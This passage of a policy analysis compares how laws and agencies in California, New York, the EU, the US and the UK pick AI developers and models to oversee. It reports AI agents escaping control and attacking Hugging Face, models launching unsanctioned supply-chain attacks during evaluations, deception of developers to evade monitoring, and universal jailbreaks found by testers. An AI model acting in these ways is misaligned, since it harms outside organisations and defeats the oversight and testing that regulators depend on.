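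California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. It can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the compute or revenue threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's compute threshold without new legislation.

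### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

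The amendments to New York's RAISE Act made it similar to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, and the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. New York also now distinguishes between frontier developers and large frontier developers.

The main difference is the supervisor. New York's original bill would have let the state's Attorney General read companies' unredacted safety plans. In the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office can write detailed rules, while California's disaster agency can do so only in a narrow area. The New York office and the Attorney General can both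 enforce parts of the act against large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California allows. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves and, if they are privately held, their owners. They pay a share of the department's cost of administering these filings, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The office will therefore have a list of the largest developers from the start, and it won't have to maintain that list on a fixed budget as more companies qualify.

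The penalties are small for companies of this size. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file. A large developer's first penalty would be at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, while the EU can fine a provider up to 3%.

### Federal attempts to override the states

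In December 2026 California's law has been in force for almost a year and New York's is about to start. Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws. The Senate rejected the first attempt 99 to 1, and the second, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. President Trump then signed an executive order targeting state regulation, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act a few days later, as the National Law Review notes. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the federal government can challenge state laws in court.

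By June 2026 the debate had moved on to what a federal law should contain. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint from OpenAI and a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. In its own blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group ARI counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks.

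California's disaster agency may let developers follow federal rules on incident reports instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least as strict, and New York's office has a similar power. California's Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with federal ones where that suits the purposes of SB 53.

### What the revenue test adds and misses

The legislators wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute test already largely achieves this. On Heim and Koessler's figures, a training run that reaches the threshold still costs tens of millions of dollars, which few universities or small companies can pay for one model. The revenue test spares mostly young companies that can afford such a run, and some of them are at the frontier.

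The revenue test will matter more as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will more than triple between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. Many of those models will be unremarkable by then, and the revenue test will exempt their smaller developers from writing full safety frameworks, leaving officials with fewer unnecessary ones to read.

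The heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, so the revenue test cannot bring in a model that the compute test missed. DeepSeek-V3 used about one-thirtieth of the compute set as the state threshold, so it falls outside whatever its developer earns. Legislators acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

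The test can also miss a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but little revenue. If the laboratory only uses its models internally, it doesn't have to publish the basic report, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. It also doesn't have to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, since only large developers do. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the state would have little other information about it, and nobody outside the company could examine its models.

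The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth, because it uses the previous year's revenue. A company that earns $400 million one year and $3 billion the next doesn't count as a large developer until the third year. The test counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI, so a large oil company that trained one model just above 10^26 FLOP would have the same duties as a leading AI company.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

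*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, argues that laws should select companies by what they spend on AI research and development. Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, wrote it with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan before joining the White House's science office.

Their case rests partly on the weaknesses of compute as a measure, but they also think the model is the wrong thing to regulate. Some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than from the properties of a model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its security, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Other dangers come from several models working together. One model might be a skilled autonomous agent without dangerous biological knowledge, while a weaker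 one has the knowledge but can't act on it. Together they may pose a risk that testing each separately wouldn't reveal.

A law about models must also define "new model", which is hard when developers constantly retrain, combine and extend old ones. Under a law about companies, a developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and report large changes in between, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

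Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance and pharmaceuticals. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, because a drug doesn't change after it leaves the factory. They supervise many banks and insurers as companies, because one failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking, since a developer keeps changing its models and must keep defending them against new attacks. New York's choice of its financial regulator fits this comparison.

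Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is only illustrative, and legislators could count spending on computing alone or combine spending with other tests. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American companies were at the frontier, few enough for a small office to know each one well.

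The table applies SB 53 and the sample rule to five invented developers.

| Developer | Compute of largest model (FLOP) | Revenue last year | AI research spending last year | Under SB 53 | Under the $1 billion spending rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Large frontier developer | Covered |
| Laboratory with no product | 3 × 10^26 | None | $2 billion | Frontier developer | Covered |
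| Technology company with efficient models | 6 × 10^25 | $50 billion | $3 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Oil company with one large model | 1.1 × 10^26 | $400 billion | $300 million | Large frontier developer | Not covered |
| Small company with a dangerous model | 4 × 10^24 | $20 million | $50 million | Not covered | Not covered |

Neither rule covers the small company, but the spending rule gives more sensible results for the middle three. Investors' money counts as soon as the laboratory spends it, and oil sales don't count.

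That last row is the most serious objection to the proposal, and Ball and Ramakrishnan raise it themselves. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, models well behind the best ones could help someone make a biological weapon. They reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. If only a few smaller companies had the dangerous capability, legislators could write a second set of company rules for them. If many did, the options would be strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty, or heavy investment in protecting infrastructure. This reply justifies company-level rules as one part of a system, but an oversight body would need some other way to find a small company with a dangerous model.

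A developer might also avoid the rule by splitting its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. SB 53 addresses the same problem by combining affiliates' revenue.

Research spending is harder to account for. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds because someone must decide whether to count failed training runs or the generation of synthetic data. A spending threshold would require similar decisions about how much of a data centre's cost is research when the same chips also serve customers, and whether to count chips when a company buys them or as it uses them up. These decisions would hardly matter for a company spending $15 billion, but they would matter a great deal for one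 near the $1 billion threshold. Far fewer companies are likely to be near that threshold, however, than there are models near any compute threshold.

Ball earlier objected that a moving compute threshold would cover only companies that already test seriously. The same objection applies to his own proposal, because a $1 billion spending rule covers roughly the same companies. The 2025 paper indirectly answers this objection by treating evidence gathering as perhaps the main purpose of regulation at this stage. The public depends on these companies for most of what it knows about the risks, so a government has reason to question even a careful one.

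SB 53 is a compromise between the two approaches. It covers developers based on their compute and revenue, but many of its duties concern the company as a whole, including its security against theft and its internal governance. Two months before the legislature passed the bill, Ball and Ramakrishnan described a compute trigger with company-level duties as a possible intermediate step.

### California's suit against OpenAI

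California began preparing to enforce its AI laws soon after Newsom signed SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

In an early public dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and called the relevant wording in its safety framework ambiguous. The state would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so vague wording in a framework makes violations harder to identify.

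After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California acted more openly. By early September, Bonta was investigating OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he already had a formal relationship with the company because he had approved its 2025 restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments. His office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

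The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds for the suit. They are the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which deals with interference in rights that a community shares. SB 53 is not one of the stated grounds. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

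Some of these allegations resemble breaches of SB 53, which forbids large developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk or departing from their published frameworks. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under that law. But the older laws don't require the state to prove that a model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or that a danger was catastrophic.

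The break-in also does not clearly meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Two of the four kinds of incident require death or injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models were in a cybersecurity test at the time. It is debatable whether that test was designed to provoke an escape, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident under SB 53.

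Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and to order the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counted violations.

This investigation was prompted by an incident, so it began only after the damage was done, and OpenAI itself learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A less visible failure at another company might have attracted no attention. A spokesperson quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company had identified. That may be true of the underlying problem, but an attack on another company's servers is a good reason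 to look at one developer first.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office during the investigation that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Bonta still accuses the company of obstructing him. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The court has yet to rule on these allegations. If they are true, the state didn't get a full account of the incidents even though it had the legal power to demand documents.

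Other states have also used general laws against OpenAI. Boone counts at least eight that had already sued over harm to ChatGPT's users, and Florida's Attorney General sued under the state's law against unfair trade practices. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to cover monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Goryachev (2026) in *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*. The company had opposed the law a year earlier.

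## Choosing by number of users and type of product

A developer's training compute and revenue don't measure how many people use its models. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, the European Commission directly supervises any online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has chosen companies by type of product. In 2025 it questioned seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions.

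### The 45-million rule

The DSA sets basic duties for all online platforms and search engines and heavier ones for the largest. A provider above the threshold must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. It must also undergo an independent audit every year and give data to approved researchers. Legislators reasoned that failures at services this large can harm people in many countries and may be hard to detect, according to the European Commission's report *on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025).

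Platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly EU users every six months. The Commission can ask how they calculated the number, and it designates the services above 45 million. It publishes the companies' own figures without endorsing their methods, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out. The method matters most for services near the threshold. The gaming platform Roblox declared 46.6 million users, so a slightly stricter way of counting could have put it below 45 million.

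The Commission must adjust the threshold if the EU's population moves at least 5% from its 2020 level. By late 2025 the population had grown by 2.7 million, well under 1%. Even if the threshold stays the same, the caseload should grow more slowly than under a fixed compute threshold, because a limited number of services can attract a tenth of the population. By August 2026 the Commission supervised 28 such services, more than it expected when it proposed the law.

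The Commission can designate a platform quickly, but examining it takes much longer. The shopping site Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. The Commission designated Temu, another shopping site, in May 2024, opened proceedings that October and fined it €200 million in May 2026.

### ChatGPT's designation

OpenAI publishes EU user figures only for ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web.

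| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

Search Engine Land reported the first two figures, and the latest is on OpenAI's help page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. In March 2025 the service was fewer than 4 million users below the threshold. Six months later its user count was more than two and a half times the threshold.

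OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure on 22 October 2025 (Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*). In February 2026 Commissioner Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish the procedure by the end of March (Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026)). The Commission was still undecided in late April, when OpenAI announced about 159 million users (Brandstätter's *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026)). It designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August. The heavier duties apply by January 2027 (the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

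ChatGPT and Shein were both far above the DSA's user threshold, but the Commission spent ten months considering ChatGPT and two considering Shein. ChatGPT took longer because the DSA has no category for chatbots, while Shein was plainly a marketplace.

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT clearly fits when it searches the web, which they say it does for 46% of queries. They would also include answers that come only from the model's training, because training condenses much of the internet into something people can query on any subject, as they would an index. Since ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, they think all its users should count towards the threshold.

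The argument about training stretches the definition of a search engine too far. A model that answers from its parameters isn't searching websites, and by the same reasoning a chatbot with no internet connection would be a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse have a better case for treating part of ChatGPT as an online platform, because paying users can build customised versions and publish them for others. But they found no precise user numbers for that feature.

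The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". This leaves unclear how much of the product the Commission can examine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, OpenAI describes only "ChatGPT search" as a search service.

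This matters because some of the most worrying reports about ChatGPT concern long conversations rather than web searches. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a New York Times investigation into how ChatGPT reinforced a user's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking his medication. The Commission seems to want the wider reading. In its press release, it claims the power to investigate the functions behind the service and, where applicable, "any related system" (European Commission).

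A chatbot inside a larger service can come under supervision sooner. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. X was already a designated platform, so the Commission didn't have to decide whether a chatbot is a search engine or wait for Grok to reach 45 million users.

Designation also brings outside help, which matters to a short-staffed oversight body. Auditors will check OpenAI's compliance, and approved researchers can request its data. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch already uses this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. The help has been limited so far. By the end of 2025, Germany's DSA regulator had received eight applications for data access, and applicants had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land.

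### Reach under the AI Act

The AI Act also has a user criterion. When the Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, it looks at, among other Annex XIII factors, whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have this impact once it "has been made available to at least 10 000 registered business users" in the EU (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The number of registered end-users is a separate factor, with no threshold.

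Ten thousand business users is a low threshold, equal to about one in 3,000 of the EU's more than 30 million businesses. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for dominant platforms, uses the same number but also requires 45 million monthly end-users. The words "made available" may lower the threshold further, since a cloud company could offer a model to 10,000 business customers on its first day, whether or not they used it. Used alone, the criterion would select most models that are commercially successful.

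The Commission is not publicly known to have designated a model using this criterion. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should eventually make such cases easier to find. Much of the discussion of designation is still about what the Commission could do. In May 2026, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argued that it could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP, but based this on the model's biological abilities rather than its reach.

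Lawyers may also disagree about whether reach alone is enough for the Commission to designate a model. Article 51 allows it to designate a model with capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Act's preamble presents reach as an alternative to high capability. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the article more narrowly, as requiring high-impact capabilities. On that interpretation, the Commission couldn't designate a model that lacked them, even if 100 million people used it.

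A practical argument for the wider interpretation is that some risks, such as those from bias, depend on wide use whatever the model's capabilities, as Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) point out in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. A slight political slant matters little in a model with a thousand users but could matter a great deal in one that a tenth of voters consult before an election. The study, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure reach, though it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

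### The FTC's orders to seven companies

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. They were Google's parent Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand written answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

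In *FTC Launches Inquiry into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* (2025), the FTC explained its concern that chatbots can imitate human feelings and talk like a friend, which may lead people, especially children and teenagers, to trust them and form relationships with them. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, develop and approve characters, make money from engagement, enforce age limits, and handle personal information from conversations.

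The announcement gives no user threshold and doesn't explain the choice of these seven companies. Two events in August 2025 probably influenced the choice. Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI. The list leaves out Replika, one of the oldest companion apps. US law also encourages short lists, because a federal agency generally needs White House clearance before it asks ten or more companies the same questions.

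A section 6(b) study usually leads to a public report, which can take years. The FTC questioned social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024. Character.AI acted much sooner, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It mentioned questions from regulators among its reasons, but it was also facing lawsuits and bad press, so it is hard to say how much the FTC's questions contributed.

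California put the same kind of choice into law that month. SB 243, a separate law from SB 53, requires companion chatbot operators of any size to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts.

### Character.AI

On Character.AI, people talk to invented characters, many of them made by other users. The service opened to the public in September 2022, and in 2025 the company reported about 20 million monthly users worldwide. It said fewer than a tenth were under 18, which could still mean more than a million children and teenagers.

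In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son in Florida that February. In September 2025 another family sued over the death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado in November 2023. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle these and other cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the deaths.

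Character.AI, once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of users' conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service would continue and that the buyer would receive user data, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

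The table applies the main criteria to the company.

| Criterion | Would it have selected Character.AI? | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Probably not; nothing suggests its models were that large | None |
| Revenue above $500 million | No | None |
| 45 million monthly users in the EU | No; it had about 20 million worldwide | None |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | Probably not; it was a consumer product | None |
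| Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking | Probably not | None |
| Type of product: a companion chatbot open to teenagers | Yes | September 2022, at launch |
| Track record | Yes | October 2024, when Garcia sued |

Character.AI probably fitted the DSA's definition of an online platform, because it published characters made by its users, much as ChatGPT does with customised versions. But it would have stayed below the DSA's user threshold even if all its users had lived in the EU. Tests for dangerous capabilities would not have covered the problems raised in the lawsuits, which were emotional dependence and unsuitable conversations with minors.

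An oversight body that chose companies by track record would have selected Character.AI only after both deaths. The FTC issued its orders 11 months after Garcia sued. Only the type of product could have drawn attention to the company before anyone was hurt, and in 2022 an oversight body would have had to judge companion chatbots risky on little evidence from earlier products.

An oversight body can also easily lose a chatbot's track record when the chatbot is sold to another company. The buyer may have no history of chatbot incidents, even though it will run the same service. A body that keeps records only by company would have to start again, so it makes sense to keep them by product as well.

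### Deployment scale as a criterion

User numbers are most useful for harms that each user has a small chance of suffering. Suppose a general chatbot with 200 million users seriously harms one in a million of them each year, and a companion chatbot with 20 million users seriously harms one in 100,000. Each harms 200 people a year, yet an oversight body that looks only at user numbers would give the general chatbot much higher priority. In practice the rates are usually unknown, but the type of product gives some idea of which service is likely to have the higher one.

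Choosing by type of product alone would select too many companies, because small developers can build a companion app on someone else's model. The two criteria work better together. A regulator could choose a risky type of product and then start with the services that have the most users, or the most users under 18. Because the threshold is 45 million users for every kind of service, the Commission can't select a smaller service for these heavier duties, however risky its type.

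User numbers are a poor guide to rare but very large harms. One person using a model that is good at hacking could do more damage than millions of people asking for recipes. The criterion also misses models that developers use only internally, because they have no outside users.

Deployment scale also can't be used to select a new service for pre-deployment testing, because the service has no users yet. By the time OpenAI published a figure above the threshold, ChatGPT search had been averaging 120 million monthly users in the EU. Once a service is on the list, the DSA partly makes up for this by requiring the provider to assess the risks of important new features before launching them. OpenAI will have to do this for future additions to ChatGPT, but a new competitor can launch the same features without an assessment.

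Users of open-weight models are the hardest to count. An oversight body can look up a model's downloads on Hugging Face, but a company serving a million customers may have downloaded it only once, while one developer's computers may have fetched the same file a thousand times. People can also share copies elsewhere, and those who run a model on their own machines don't have to register with anyone. Download counts can show roughly which open-weight models are popular with developers, but not whether a model has passed 45 million users, or even 10,000 businesses.

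## How the UK AI Security Institute chooses models to test

No law specifies which models the UK's AI Security Institute must examine, so it has to predict which ones are dangerous enough to be worth testing. It then has to obtain them from a cooperative developer or, if the weights are open, download them.

### The selection rule

In February 2024, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, named training compute and expected accessibility as its proxies for risk, but gave no threshold or formula. It planned to focus on the most advanced systems, whether their developers released them openly or controlled access to them. Its definition of advanced systems also included narrow models that could cause harm in one field.

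In this rule, compute helps to predict what a model can do, while accessibility indicates how many people could misuse it and whether anyone could stop them. The developer of a closed model can ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. None of this is possible once people have downloaded an open-weight model, so such a model may be worth testing before a somewhat more capable closed one.

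Eight months later, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said the institute had focused on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones in general capability. It could identify these models using scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to perform better when trained with more compute. The institute acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky systems, and it hoped to develop a robust way of finding models that might make "concerning capability jumps". This account did not mention accessibility.

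The institute doesn't appear to have published that more robust method, or any formal replacement for the 2024 rule. But the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, explains why it tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released. Both performed like closed models four to seven months older, so neither would have qualified as matching the state of the art. Accessibility evidently still counts, and the institute seems to look for the leading open-weight models separately from the leading closed ones.

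### The testing record

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025, but it combines their results and doesn't name the models or companies. Before this report, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether most of its model choices follow its rule.

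The table shows the AI Security Institute's main publicised tests of named models, taken from *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its publications that runs to late October 2026.

| Results published | Model | Developer | Weights | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Closed | Pre-deployment, with the American centre |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Closed | Pre-deployment, with the American centre |
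| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | Alignment (whether models act as intended), including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed | Cyber |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | Cyber |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Z.ai and DeepSeek | Open | Cyber, after release |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open release planned | Cyber, after launch but before release of the weights |
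| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | Unsanctioned attacks in simulations |

Every closed model in the table comes from Anthropic or OpenAI. Google DeepMind and Microsoft appear in the list of publications as partners, and Microsoft's agreement covers the evaluation of high-risk capabilities, but the list includes no test of a named model from either company. Meta, xAI and Amazon don't appear in the list.

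The institute may still have tested these companies' models without publishing the results. It doesn't appear to have explained the omissions, and the likely reasons differ by company. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that xAI has agreed to government testing in the US, so the company doesn't object to such testing in principle and may have no equivalent arrangement with the UK. Meta has released many open-weight models, which the institute could test without asking. If the institute skipped those, it probably didn't expect them to lead in the areas it cares about. It may have thought the same of Amazon's models.

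The institute has also studied specialised models that a search for the most advanced general-purpose models would miss. In October 2026 it published work on whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes open-weight protein models safer. The method was effective, but further training could undo it.

The GPT-6 Astra test shows a different limit of the 2024 rule. The institute found that in simulations this model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Training compute may help to predict whether a model is able to carry out such an attack, but it is a poor guide to whether the model tends to do so without permission.

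### Testing in stages

After the AI Security Institute chooses a model, it must decide how deeply to test it. In October 2024 it described a pilot system with three tiers of testing, in which worrying results from a quicker tier trigger a slower one. It called the tiers a work in progress.

| Tier | Methods | When to use it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Light | Automated tests across many areas | To find possible concerns quickly | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
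| 2. Standard | Prompts and tools adapted to the model, new attacks on its safeguards, some expert probing | When tier 1 suggests a relevant improvement on the best earlier models | One to two weeks |
| 3. Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies with human participants | When capabilities have jumped or tier 2 results are concerning | Several weeks |

Testing a model in all three tiers, one after another, would take more than a month. Developers often allow less time than that before a release, so the institute prepares its tests and a draft report before it receives the model. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar version.

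The second tier's trigger depends on how a new model compares with the best earlier ones, so an open-weight model that only equals a closed model from four months ago might never get past tier 1. Yet its release could be more dangerous than the closed model's, because anyone can remove its safeguards. The institute partly makes up for this by giving open-weight models separate attention.

Although agent tasks don't fit neatly into one tier, the institute classes them as automated tests because a computer can check whether the agent succeeded. In a "capture the flag" task, for example, the agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.

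The institute used tasks like this on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each task tests only one skill, but a real attack combines many, so the institute also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack.

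One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the institute learned little about its ability to attack the equipment. Neither range had defenders, so the institute couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

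The computing for these tests is cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to the AI Security Institute. Ten attempts with Claude Opus would cost about $850, probably less than a specialist earns in a few days.

Expert work is harder to scale, and better safeguards make it slower. The AI Security Institute has found a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, for every system it has tested, so the useful result is how long it took. When the institute compared two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a known jailbreak on the first, but developing a new one for the second took more than seven hours.

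Studies with human participants take the most effort, and the institute considers it impractical to run them for every kind of risk. In one, people without scientific training tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used advanced AI models as for those who had only the internet. The institute can use a study like this to learn what level of ability should cause concern, then track that ability in later models with automated tests, which take less effort.

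Testing can also endanger outsiders. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests. Deep testing therefore requires containing the model as well as paying experts, and the most capable models are probably the hardest to contain.

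### The circularity of capability indicators

Capability indicators would be the best basis for choosing models, but an oversight body that wants to give its deepest tests to the models with the most dangerous capabilities may need those tests to identify those models. It can start with quick tests, forecasts or the developer's own results, but each of these can be wrong.

#### Quick tests

The tier system depends on light tests flagging every model that needs more thorough testing. The institute has said it is an open scientific question how far one tier can substitute for the next, and it specifically mentioned false negatives, meaning dangerous models that pass the light tests.

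Kimi K3 shows how this could happen. Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026, and the institute tested it jointly with the American centre, then called CAISI. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted (CAISI, 2026). One was ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code they like. The most cyber-capable models achieved this on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

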